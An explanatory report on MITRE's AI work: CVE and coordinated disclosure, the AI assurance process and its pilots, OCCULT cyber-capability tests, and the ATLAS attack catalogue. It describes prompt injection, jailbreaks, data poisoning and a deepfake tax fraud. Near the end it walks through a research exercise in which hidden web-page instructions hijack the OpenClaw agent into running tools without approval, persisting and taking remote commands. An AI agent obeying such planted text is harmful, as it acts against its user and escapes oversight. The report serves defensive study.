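# MITRE's work on AI assurance, AI attack cataloguing and vulnerability disclosure

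## What MITRE is and how security flaws are normally disclosed

The MITRE Corporation is a private American non-profit that does research and engineering for the US federal government. It tests AI systems for government agencies and keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It also operates the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, or CVE, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a standard identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE began in 1999, and most of the computer security industry now relies on it. Researchers who want an orderly way to report flaws in AI models have looked to CVE as an example. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a list of "Common Flaws and Exposures" by analogy. Whether CVE is a good example for AI depends on its role. It names vulnerabilities, but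 other people have to rank and fix them, and an identifier does not oblige anyone to do so.

### MITRE's money and its six centers

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded MITRE in Bedford, Massachusetts, in 1958, according to FFXnow. Its main campus is now in McLean, Virginia. MITRE is a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) organisation, the legal form of most American charities, and took in $2.48 billion in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. MITRE's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Single Audit Report* attributes $2.37 billion of the 2024 total to contracts under which the customer reimburses MITRE's expenses, sometimes with a fixed fee on top. A small subsidiary, MITRE Engenuity, works for commercial customers.

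MITRE spent $2.27 billion of federal money in 2025, according to *Audit 398758* (ProcurementExpress, 2026), a copy of federal audit data. That is down from $2.41 billion in *Audit 354884* (ProcurementExpress, 2025). The largest drop was in money from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of the agency that pays for CVE, which fell from $223 million to $144 million. Staff numbers have also fallen. MITRE employed 10,374 people at some point in 2024, and in April 2025 it announced 442 layoffs. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) links the layoffs to the Trump administration's contract cuts. *How many employees does MITRE have?* (Revelio Labs, 2026) gives a rough outside estimate of 8,584 employees for June 2026.

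MITRE does most of its work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run for the government under special rules. MITRE (2025) counts 42 FFRDCs in the United States. MITRE operates six of them, all listed on its home page.

| Center | Sponsor | Federal money MITRE spent in 2025, by agency |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense | $1.30 billion |
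| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services | $188 million |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration | $174 million |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI) | Department of Homeland Security | $144 million |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce | $125 million (Internal Revenue Service), $67 million (Veterans Affairs) |
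| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $30 million |

Each sum is an agency total, so it may include work outside the center listed in the same row. Another $197 million went to classified projects.

### What the rules allow and forbid

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, sets the terms for these centers in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. (A 2025 rewrite, *Part 35* (2025), puts the FFRDC rules in a new Subpart 35.4, though MITRE was still citing 35.017 that December.) An agency may use an FFRDC for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. The center gets more access than a normal contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and to the agency's employees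 and installations. In return, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency.

An FFRDC's privileged access and the limits on its conflicts of interest depend on each other. A radar manufacturer will let an outside engineer study its designs only if the engineer's employer does not sell radars. The government therefore does not intend an FFRDC to use its privileged information, or its access to facilities, to compete with private firms. MITRE goes further and says the law bars FFRDCs from manufacturing products or competing directly with industry. A center may work for organisations other than its sponsor, but only if the private sector does not offer that work.

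Independence here mainly means independence from industry. The sponsor manages, monitors and funds the center, and has a right to know what it does. An AI company considering telling MITRE about a serious flaw in confidence would have good reason to ask which agency was sponsoring the work.

### Which center runs CVE

The Department of Homeland Security sponsors CVE, although not every source agrees. The glossary in Cattell and colleagues places CVE under the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, the center that NIST sponsors, but this appears to be a mistake. The CVE Program (2024) names HSSEDI, the Homeland Security center, as its manager and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, as its sponsor. The CVE Foundation (2025), a group that wants to move the program to an independent non-profit, gives the same account and adds that the National Security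 Agency and NIST were the first funders. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes MITRE as acting as Homeland Security's FFRDC and holding the copyright in the CVE List. MITRE has run NIST's separate center only since 2014, under a contract that MITRE (2024) announced would extend through 2029. The confusion may arise because NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product data to CVE records.

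In April 2024, CISA placed an order with MITRE for work that included CVE, worth up to $57.8 million and running to March 2026 at the latest, according to HigherGov's *70RSAT20D00000001-70RCSJ24FR0000018*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. The order also pays for general engineering and acquisition advice and for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a related MITRE list, so the total is not the price of CVE alone, though people sometimes treat it that way. In November 2025, Homeland Security renewed the umbrella contract for HSSEDI, with a ceiling of $400 million and an ordering period to 16 November 2026, according to HigherGov's *70RSAT26D00000001*.

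The CVE Foundation holds that only the US government can fund an FFRDC, which would limit who could pay for CVE in future. The Federal Acquisition Regulation appears looser, since it defines a "nonsponsor" as any organisation, inside or outside the federal government, that funds specific work by a center. HSSEDI's own agreement with its sponsor could still be stricter.

### How an ordinary bug becomes public

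Suppose a researcher is examining a file-sharing program used by offices. The program requires a password on its login page but doesn't check it again when someone opens a download link directly. The researcher changes one digit in a link and receives another customer's payroll file.

She could post this online, but criminals would learn of it at the same time as the supplier. She could also keep quiet and hope that nobody else tries changing the digit. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure developed as an alternative to both. Cattell and colleagues define it as a process in which the public learns of a vulnerability only after the supplier has received a report and had enough time to deal with it.

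The researcher, known as the finder, writes privately to the supplier and describes how to reproduce the problem, including which version she used, which link she changed and what she got back. The supplier's engineers repeat her steps. If they see the same result, they work out which versions have the bug and start on a fix. Meanwhile, both sides keep the problem private. The length of this period depends on custom and negotiation, and 45 to 90 days is common. A deadline helps the finder because without one the supplier might delay indefinitely.

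Then the supplier releases a corrected version and publishes an advisory, a short notice telling customers what was wrong and which version to install. Someone authorized to assign CVE identifiers gives the flaw one, and a public record appears under that number. The finder may also publish her own account. After that, attackers can read about the bug as easily as customers can, so any office that does not install the update is worse off than before. Publication is still worthwhile because customers can hardly act on a danger they have not heard of.

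The process also protects the finder. Companies have sometimes responded to bug reports by turning to lawyers, and a record of reporting the flaw privately and waiting for a fix is evidence of good faith. Governments have come to expect the practice. Cattell and colleagues list US civilian agencies, many federal IT contractors and makers of medical devices among those required or officially advised to follow it, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires it of software manufacturers. These duties come from law and regulation, and assigning a CVE identifier to a flaw does not create any.

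Disclosure is harder when a bug affects more than one supplier. Suppose the bug is in a small free library for opening compressed files, which forty companies have built into their products. The finder may know of only three of them. If the first company to finish its fix announces it at once, it exposes the customers of the other thirty-nine. A coordinator tracks down the suppliers that use the library, passes them the report in confidence, and tries to get them to agree on a single publication date. It can also step in when a supplier ignores the finder or disputes the bug. The best-known American coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC). A coordinator mainly contributes its contacts at the suppliers and its reputation for keeping reports confidential. It cannot write the fixes, and it depends on the suppliers' cooperation.

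### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, flaws and incidents

Which reporting system will accept a problem depends on the differences between the terms "flaw", "weakness" and "vulnerability", although in everyday speech all three describe the payroll bug.

A *weakness* is a kind of mistake, such as forgetting to check whether a user has permission, that programmers make in thousands of unrelated products. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists these kinds of mistake. A *vulnerability* is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product. The CVE program's definition, as Cattell and colleagues give it, covers software, firmware, hardware and service components, and requires a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means someone can read or change something in the system that they should not, or stop it from working. The missing check in the file-sharing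 program is a vulnerability because it exposes payroll files.

An *AI flaw* is broader than a vulnerability. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might be supposed to refuse questions about doses, but answer them when the customer claims to be a nurse. This is plainly a flaw, but it is hard to call it a vulnerability in the CVE sense, because nobody has stolen or altered any data and the service is running normally. An *AI incident* is an event that results in harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a customer ending up in hospital after taking the dose that the chatbot recommended. A flaw can exist for years without causing an incident.

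Definitions of "flaw" and "vulnerability" vary. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, so behaviour has to be judged against the developer's own documentation. If the pharmacy never wrote down what its chatbot was for, there is little to judge it against. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by including implicit policies in their definition, but this leaves more room for argument about what those policies are. They also define "vulnerability" more loosely than CVE does, as any set of conditions that may lead to an incident. CVE's narrower meaning is more useful for judging what CVE can handle.

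Three kinds of attack come up often. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places where an AI system will read it, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Data poisoning* means planting false or doctored examples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen.

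### Model, product and hosted service

The bug in the file-sharing program was clearly in a numbered version of a piece of software. AI systems have more layers. The *model* is the set of weights, a very large file of numbers that training produces. The *product* is the software around the model, including the model's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and any tools it can operate. The *hosted service* is the product running on a company's computers. Customers reach it through a website or a programming interface and never hold a copy.

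Many products can use the same AI model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People can use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the channel and even the user's location, because local law can matter. Most reporting forms have a structured field only for the model's name.

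The layer determines who has to act. If the pharmacy left a permission check out of its chatbot's software, the pharmacy can add it, and no other customer of the model is at risk. If the fault is in the weights, every product built on them may share it. Some jailbreaks even work on models from several competing developers.

Hosting also disrupts the disclosure routine. Unlike the office manager with the file-sharing program, the user of a hosted model usually can't see a version number or install an update. Cattell and colleagues note that versions are hidden from users, and add that outsiders can't reproduce a problem after it is repaired, so they may be unable to confirm that it existed. The repair is also less clear-cut, since it may mean retraining the model, changing its design or narrowing its stated purpose.

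Models also make mistakes all the time, which complicates disclosure. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. One junk email getting through is unremarkable, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs fresh training data, but a repeatable method for getting any email past it is worth reporting. In cases between these, someone has to judge whether a set of errors amounts to a flaw, and the developer usually holds the data needed to decide.

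MITRE argues that people who find vulnerabilities may prefer to bring them to it because it is a neutral third party without commercial interests, and the FFRDC rules give that claim some support. A coordinator would also have work to do, since Longpre and colleagues report that someone who finds a flaw affecting several AI developers has to notify each of them herself. But while anyone with a copy of the file-sharing program could have tested it, only a few companies have the weights of the leading hosted models, the records of how people use them and the engineers able to retrain them. Section 35.017 doesn't require those companies to give MITRE access. What can a neutral outsider do about flaws in AI models when the firms that built them have most of the expertise and evidence?

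## MITRE's process for assuring government AI systems

Most of MITRE's AI work for the government gets around the problem of access to models by starting with an agency, which brings in a system it is thinking of buying, is building or already uses. MITRE's engineers then examine how the system behaves in the job the agency has in mind. MITRE calls this *AI assurance*, by which it means finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI-enabled system throughout its life. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Assurance* that trying to assure AI in general is not very useful and perhaps not feasible. The same language model might be safe enough for searching a department's travel policy but unsafe for advising a pilot.

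### The lab and its equipment

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab at its McLean headquarters on 25 March 2024. The lab serves federal agencies first, though MITRE (2024) promised at the opening that private companies would soon be able to bring in systems too. It concentrates on uses where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as national security, healthcare and transportation. Staff assess whether a system works consistently, safely and securely, whether it has harmful biases, and whether users can control what happens to their information. The lab also helps agencies write requirements for systems they don't yet have. Miles Thompson, who leads MITRE's AI assurance solutions, said in FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks* that MITRE had worked on AI for roughly ten years and would now provide these assessments "as a service".

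In a slide deck from August 2024, MITRE (2024) describes two instrumented rooms where researchers watch people use an AI system in a simulated job. A web-based "test harness" records what users do on screen and collects their reactions. In a separate sandbox for language models, engineers can measure whether an application retrieves the right documents and how often it makes things up. The lab also has a guide to red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and a searchable collection of metrics, datasets and methods, to which MITRE planned to add anonymized incidents from ATLAS. For computing power, the lab can use MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a cluster of 248 Nvidia H100 chips. That is enough for serious experiments, but leading developers train their models on many thousands of such chips.

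### Four steps and a plan

Robbins and colleagues want a team to complete four steps before anyone deploys a system, and to repeat them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The team first discovers the *assurance needs*, the things the system has to get right. It analyzes the agency's problem, the proposed AI and its expected effects, and considers how people might foreseeably misuse the system. Known problems with similar systems are a useful guide. Next, the team characterizes the risks. It roughly estimates how severe and likely each one is, drawing on experts, published material and quick trials, and ranks them by importance to the agency's mission.

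In the third step, evaluation, engineers test the components separately, then the whole system, then the system with its users and in working conditions. Early in development, a session with a paper mock-up may be enough. Finally, the team manages the risks it has found, for example by redesigning the software, restricting access to sensitive data or training the staff. It then has to measure the risks again because each fix changes the system.

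The team records all this in an *assurance plan*, which stays with the system for as long as anyone uses it. One part covers the assurance work, including who does it, who approves it and by when. Another describes the system, its testable requirements and its risks. The rest covers the system's use after deployment: which versions of each component to run, which changes call for new tests, who monitors the system and how people report problems. The reporting procedure sets deadlines for reviewing and resolving problems, so it somewhat resembles vulnerability disclosure for a single system. Agencies will find it hard to follow the plan's version requirements for a hosted model, because they usually can't see which version is running.

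### Interviewing an agency about its risks

*Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes the first step, an interview in four phases, ideally spread over three sessions. In "Understand", the agency explains its problem, the proposed system and the points at which people interact with it. In "Identify", the agency describes its concerns. In "Discover", the interviewers use a map of possible needs and descriptions of similar cases to raise risks that nobody has mentioned. In "Prioritize", the agency ranks its needs by the severity and likelihood of the harm if it neglects them, both now and at deployment. The agency then receives a report with priorities and recommendations.

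The repository of past cases for interviewers to draw on was still "a future effort" in October 2024, according to Ward and colleagues. It would grow as more agencies went through the interview. The protocol was also largely manual and relied on experts to run it.

The Discover phase uses the AI Assurance Landscape, a map that sorts 66 needs into 11 categories. In MITRE's wording, a system should be integrity enabled, effective, secure, governable, safe, accountable, private, interpretable, equitable, human empowered and civil. In *The AI Assurance Landscape*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) wanted a common vocabulary because organizations had published more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on the subject, often using the same terms in different ways.

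Ward and colleagues at MITRE reviewed about 50 documents and took most of their concepts from the ten most comprehensive, starting with a 2020 survey of AI principles and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They then checked random samples of the others until they found nothing more to change. Most of this material dates from mid-2023 or earlier. The total of 66 includes repeated labels, such as "transparent", which appears in seven categories. Counting each label once leaves 50. The map is still a reasonable prompt for an interview, but a system that satisfies every item on it is not necessarily safe.

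### A hospital robot, step by step

The pilot MITRE has described most fully concerns a hospital robot. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and installed its own software so the robot could take patients' vital signs without touching them. After a clinician gives it a task, the robot drives to the patient's room, checks the patient's identity, takes measurements with a camera, enters them in the medical records and returns to its starting point.

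While the engineers were still building the robot, the team identified its assurance needs by writing down what it was for and what it had to do. Some of these needs went beyond conventional safety requirements. For instance, patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so wasting their time counted as a problem.

The team identified two main hazards when it characterized the risks. The robot might mistake one patient for another, and a doctor might then treat someone based on a neighboring patient's readings. The robot might also get lost, which the team expected to happen often but usually to do no worse than delay care. Evaluation supported both judgments.

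The engineers managed the first hazard by having the robot confirm identity in several ways, such as by wristband, name and date of birth, so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once. For the second, they added a separate positioning system, which Robbins and colleagues compare to indoor GPS, to check the robot's estimate of its location.

These additions could fail too, so the team went through the process again with the completed robot. This time it found 58 risks and tested the robot offline, in simulation, in physical trials and with human participants. It concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though some components could be improved. The team wrote example procedures for monitoring and later changes but did not put them into practice.

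Robbins and colleagues give no failure rates, so a reader can't judge what "adequately" meant. MITRE had also written the robot's software, which made this case easier because its engineers could inspect and change the code, as they could not with a hosted model from another company.

### What the other pilots found

MITRE ran four other pilots, on an augmented-reality microscope, a biometric system, a policy search tool and a tool that recommends courses of action.

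The microscope came from a company that wanted to make cancer diagnosis faster and more accurate. The device's AI analyzed a sample and displayed the results over the pathologist's view. MITRE's team wrote software that degraded the images in ways that might occur in a real laboratory, by changing the focus and lighting, distorting the colors or darkening the edges. The system then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE gave the company a report on the risks and possible remedies, and suggested refining the technology before using it in a clinic.

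MITRE's slides also cover systems that check identity documents and faces, which are probably the "biometric system" in the white paper. The team found that the systems did not always capture usable images and that face matching worked better for some demographic groups than others. Staff could not see how the systems reached their decisions, and might trust them too much or hardly use them. The systems could also accept false data on a document, and MITRE proposed checking documents against an online database for high-security uses.

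Robbins and colleagues don't give separate results for the other two tools. They do mention that in one pilot, which they don't name, the designers had not properly used specialist knowledge about the task, and this limited the validity of the system's outputs. Standard metrics might not have revealed the problem.

The microscope pilot is the best evidence for the process, since MITRE found a specific weakness in another company's product under realistic conditions. The pilots also show that MITRE can apply the process to very different systems. But Robbins and colleagues describe the pilots as "lightweight, rapid investigations" and report no comparison with ordinary testing, so the process may not find more than a good test engineer would find without it. They also call the process repeatable, but they don't report the trial needed to show this, in which two teams would examine the same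 system separately and arrive at similar risks.

Five pilots are also very few compared with the number of ways the government uses AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone listed 124 uses in fiscal 2025, up from 82 the year before, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Holding a series of expert interviews and then running tests for each use would take a great deal of staff time.

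### Whether the findings change decisions

MITRE's published accounts of the pilots do not show that the results changed any purchase or deployment. The slides do not record whether the microscope company or any hospital acted on MITRE's advice. The robot's design did change, but MITRE was designing the robot itself.

MITRE cannot impose requirements on any of the parties involved. Under the arrangement that Robbins and colleagues propose, the agency's program office is responsible for the assurance plan when it buys a system, testers check the system independently, and a regulator authorizes its use. Any of them may decide that the remaining risk is too high, or accept a risk that MITRE would not.

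Changing a standard could affect more systems than testing them one at a time. Thompson told FedScoop that the Federal Aviation Administration and its industry partners had talked with MITRE about DO-178C, an aircraft software standard. The standard did not address machine learning, and they wanted to know how it might change to do so. Thompson did not say the standard had been revised.

MITRE also hoped that other organizations would copy its lab. In April 2024, it announced a health AI assurance lab with the University of Massachusetts Chan Medical School, supported by a $555,000 state award (Fox, 2024, *MITRE, UMass launch health AI assurance lab*). The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit whose chief executive, Brian Anderson, helped found it while he was MITRE's chief digital health physician. CHAI had a much larger plan for a national network of about 30 labs to test AI before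 hospitals bought it. It dropped the plan in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

Anderson said that doctors and nurses turned out to be more interested in monitoring AI after deployment than in testing it before purchase. One well-resourced hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. MITRE's assurance plan provides for monitoring, but the robot team gave only a written example of that part.

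The labs also faced political opposition. In October 2025, the deputy secretary of Health and Human Services and the head of the Food and Drug Administration accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They wrote that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

### Newer work for NIH and NIST

NIH belongs to the same department but has continued to work with MITRE on a lab of its own. In March 2026, NIH (2026) published the findings of pilots based on real uses of AI in medical research. Researchers lacked clear guidance, shared benchmarks and standard testing tools, so they spent time and money building their own. NIH and MITRE recommended a shared lab called CORAL to provide all three. Contributors to the full report, *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026), also came from several universities, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Massachusetts General Hospital.

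As of spring 2026, the CORAL lab had been recommended but had not opened. It would help researchers test their own work rather than approve commercial products, which may make it easier to defend than CHAI's network. MITRE runs the department's research center and would be an obvious candidate to help operate the lab, so it has some self-interest in supporting the idea.

In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers, one to raise productivity in American manufacturing and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both, using its AI lab and the Federal AI Sandbox (MITRE, 2025). The centers are meant to evaluate technology and reduce the risks of insecure AI, but their main purpose is to develop AI agents and get industry to use them.

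By August 2026 the manufacturing center had launched a project to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. NIST still described the infrastructure center's work in the future tense. NIST intends both efforts as two-year sprints, so it is early to expect results.

This work is in slight tension with MITRE's role as a neutral assessor. MITRE does not sell AI agents, but it has now agreed to help put them into factories and power grids, so it has reason to want them to succeed. Another organization should probably assess the agents these centers produce.

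### OCCULT and access to models

MITRE also tests models themselves. OCCULT, a project that began in spring 2024, measures how much a language model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Marissa Dotter, one of its developers, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that most existing tests were one-off exercises or covered narrow tasks such as hacking competitions. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues tried three new tests in *OCCULT* (2025).

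One test was a multiple-choice exam on attackers' methods, which varied details of the questions so that models could not rely on memorized answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was the first to score above 90%. It scored 91.8% on 183 questions, according to GBHackers, a trade site. In another test, models studied data from an invented office network and looked for routes that an intruder could take through its accounts and permissions. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 60% on the simple tasks and did worse on the complex ones.

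In the last test, the model played the attacker in CyberLayer, a simulated network that responds to commands like a real one. Meta's Llama models and the Mixtral family performed much better than earlier models. This test is more informative than the exam because a model may know how attacks work without being able to carry one out. Dotter said the team also wanted to record which tools a model used and how easily a defender could detect it.

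The OCCULT team anticipated at least one real attack. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LameHug, malware that used an online language model to write its commands as it ran. Gianpaolo Russo, another member of the OCCULT team, said they had already built a nearly identical prototype. The scores are now out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise.

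OCCULT does not require a developer's cooperation. The researchers give a model tasks and observe what it does, and several of the models they tested are free to download. When NIST announced MITRE's two centers, it also mentioned voluntary agreements with developers of frontier models, but these are with CAISI, NIST's own center for testing such models. NIST did not mention similar access for MITRE in the announcement.

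The assurance lab depends even more on what other people know about a model. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the risks of a general-purpose model "may already be well understood", which leaves the lab to study the risks of a particular use. This is optimistic, because someone must first have found those general risks and told the people who need to know. Suppose the lab discovers that an agency's chatbot reveals personnel records when a user words a request in a certain way. MITRE can recommend a filter for that chatbot, but if the fault lies in the underlying model, the filter would not protect other agencies that use the same model. Robbins and colleagues expect developers to update their systems and standards bodies to add to risk databases as new problems emerge, but they do not explain how a warning would reach those agencies.

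## ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems

MITRE's main public source of warnings about AI is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of attacks. Its entries describe methods of attack rather than flaws in particular products. For example, an engineer who maintains an agency's chatbot can look up prompt injection, read how others have used it, and try it on her own system.

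### From threat matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Security teams, and the FBI in its advisories, use ATT&CK's vocabulary to describe what an intruder did. But ATT&CK was little help to someone worried about a corrupted training set or a copied model. Researchers had described such attacks in academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, but each used their own terms, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training site.

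MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors created the first version of ATLAS, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020. The catalogue now includes an attack from that year by Microsoft's red team on an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud computing resources. The team built a working imitation of the model by sending it many queries, then used the imitation to find requests that the model misjudged. They got the real model to approve resources it should have refused, without touching its code.

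MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with a website and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). That October, it began showing on each technique's page how attackers had used the technique in those cases (MITRE, 2021).

### The parts of the catalogue

A *tactic* is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A *technique* is a way of achieving it, and a *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique. Prompt injection, for instance, is a technique. Its sub-techniques include direct injection, in which the attacker gives instructions to the AI system himself, and indirect injection, in which the system reads the attacker's instructions in a web page or document.

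A *mitigation* is a defense against one or more techniques. A *case study* describes one attack step by step and matches each step to a technique.

On the website, the tactics are the columns of a matrix, with each one's techniques listed underneath. Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, including *initial access*, *persistence* (keeping a foothold in the system) and *exfiltration* (getting data out). The other two are specific to AI. *AI model access* covers the attacker's level of access to the model, from sending queries through a public service to holding a copy of the weights. *AI attack staging* covers preparations such as training an imitation model or planting a hidden behavior to trigger later. The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, but attackers skip stages and go back to earlier ones.

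The mitigations are fairly general. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe them as security concepts and classes of technology that can stop a technique from working. They added several in 2024, including logging the use of a model and keeping an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and datasets that went into a system. The security company ThreatConnect estimates that about 70% of the mitigations correspond to existing security controls, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained* by Vectra AI, another security company.

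### How an entry gets in

Anyone can send MITRE a case study or suggest a technique. The ATLAS website automatically checks the format of each case-study file, according to project documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. This check can catch a missing field, but people at MITRE have to judge whether the attack happened as described. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that new submission tools have made it easier to propose entries, but does not explain how MITRE weighs the evidence for those entries.

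Companies supply much of the material in ATLAS. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had an open catalogue of attacks on them and worked with MITRE to adapt parts of it for ATLAS in autumn 2025. For the first update of 2026, Zenity contributed to five more techniques and a case study on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants service. The traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI product, so conventional monitoring was likely to miss it.

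Zenity has a commercial interest in these entries. It writes that security buyers increasingly check whether a vendor's products match ATLAS, and a vendor that helps write the catalogue can expect its products to match it well. The entries may be sound, but they would be easier to trust if MITRE explained how it reviews them.

MITRE publishes changes to ATLAS in numbered releases, with a change log and a data file that other software can read. In 2024 it was making major updates twice a year, and by May 2026 it had switched to monthly releases.

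### Growth since 2021

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | none given | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | none given | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

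The first three rows come from MITRE's change log, with the latest taken from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI quotes the same log for November 2025. For May 2026, MITRE's data file (2026) contains 101 techniques. Other accounts give 170, which is compatible because CyberDefenders explains that the total is about 170 with sub-techniques included.

ATLAS releases are scheduled monthly, so the release of 27 May 2026 may not be the latest. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published on 19 August, still gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies. Either the summer releases added little or EC-Council was using the May figures.

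ATLAS has grown much faster since September 2025. MITRE added 36 techniques and 20 case studies in the four years to that month, then 35 techniques and 24 case studies in the following eight months. Much of the increase relates to AI agents, which are systems that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks.

The totals are a poor guide to how much more dangerous AI has become, because they depend on how finely MITRE divides its entries and how many people send it material. In September 2025, for example, MITRE added one technique for planting false information in an agent's context, and two sub-techniques, one for long-term memory and one for a single conversation. Some additions are old methods of attack, such as phishing, now aimed at AI systems.

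### A tax fraud in Shanghai

One of the older case studies covers a real crime in which two people in China defeated a facial recognition check and stole $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority (Liaghati and Baker, 2024).

They first acquired stolen photographs, personal details and some cheap equipment, which ATLAS would class as *resource development*. They used these to prepare false footage of their victims (*AI attack staging*). They could reach the facial recognition model through the tax system's ordinary registration process (*AI model access*). The model accepted the footage as genuine (*defense evasion*), and the pair obtained accounts on the tax system in other people's names (*initial access*). Finally, they sent invoices through the system on behalf of a shell company, and the loss of the money was the *impact*.

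The matrix helps separate the model's failure from the circumstances around it. Better facial recognition might have stopped the fraud, but so might closer checks on a new company's invoices. An engineer who saw the case only as a trick played on a camera could miss the invoice checks as a defense.

The fraudsters also didn't need to know how the model worked. They had the same access as any taxpayer and could see whether the model accepted their footage. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect against this kind of attack.

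### Taking over an AI agent

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across its user's files, accounts and messaging apps without constant supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an analysis of four recent cases involving it. In the first, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the public internet and could reach stored passwords through them. In the second, researchers put a malicious add-on in OpenClaw's public registry and pushed its downloads past 4,000 within an hour. In the third, a flaw let an attacker take over a user's computer after a single click on a link.

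The fourth case best shows how an attack on an agent differs from the Shanghai fraud. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, set up a web page containing hidden instructions, which the agent read when it visited the page (*initial access*). The instructions led the agent to run a powerful tool without the user's approval (*execution*). This placed further instructions where the agent would read them in future sessions (*persistence*). From then on, the researchers could send the agent new orders from a remote server (*command and control*).

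The agent had permission to run the tool and did so in response to a stranger's text, so nobody had to steal a password or fool a person. MITRE traces much of the danger to letting one agent both read untrusted material and have wide powers over the computer. OpenClaw also stored text from web pages in the same way as its user's commands, with no record of which to trust.

Mitigations for the HiddenLayer attack include stopping an agent from using certain tools while it handles untrusted text, and protecting its memory from tampering. MITRE also recommends human approval for destructive actions. All of these make an agent less convenient, since people use agents largely to avoid approving every step. For three of the techniques in the OpenClaw analysis, including changing an agent's configuration, MITRE listed the mitigation as still under investigation.

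### Real incidents and research exercises

ATLAS contains both real attacks, such as the Shanghai fraud, which MITRE labels "incident", and demonstrations, such as the HiddenLayer attack, which it labels "exercise". The change log counts them together, so readers cannot tell from its totals how many of the 57 case studies involved a real attacker.

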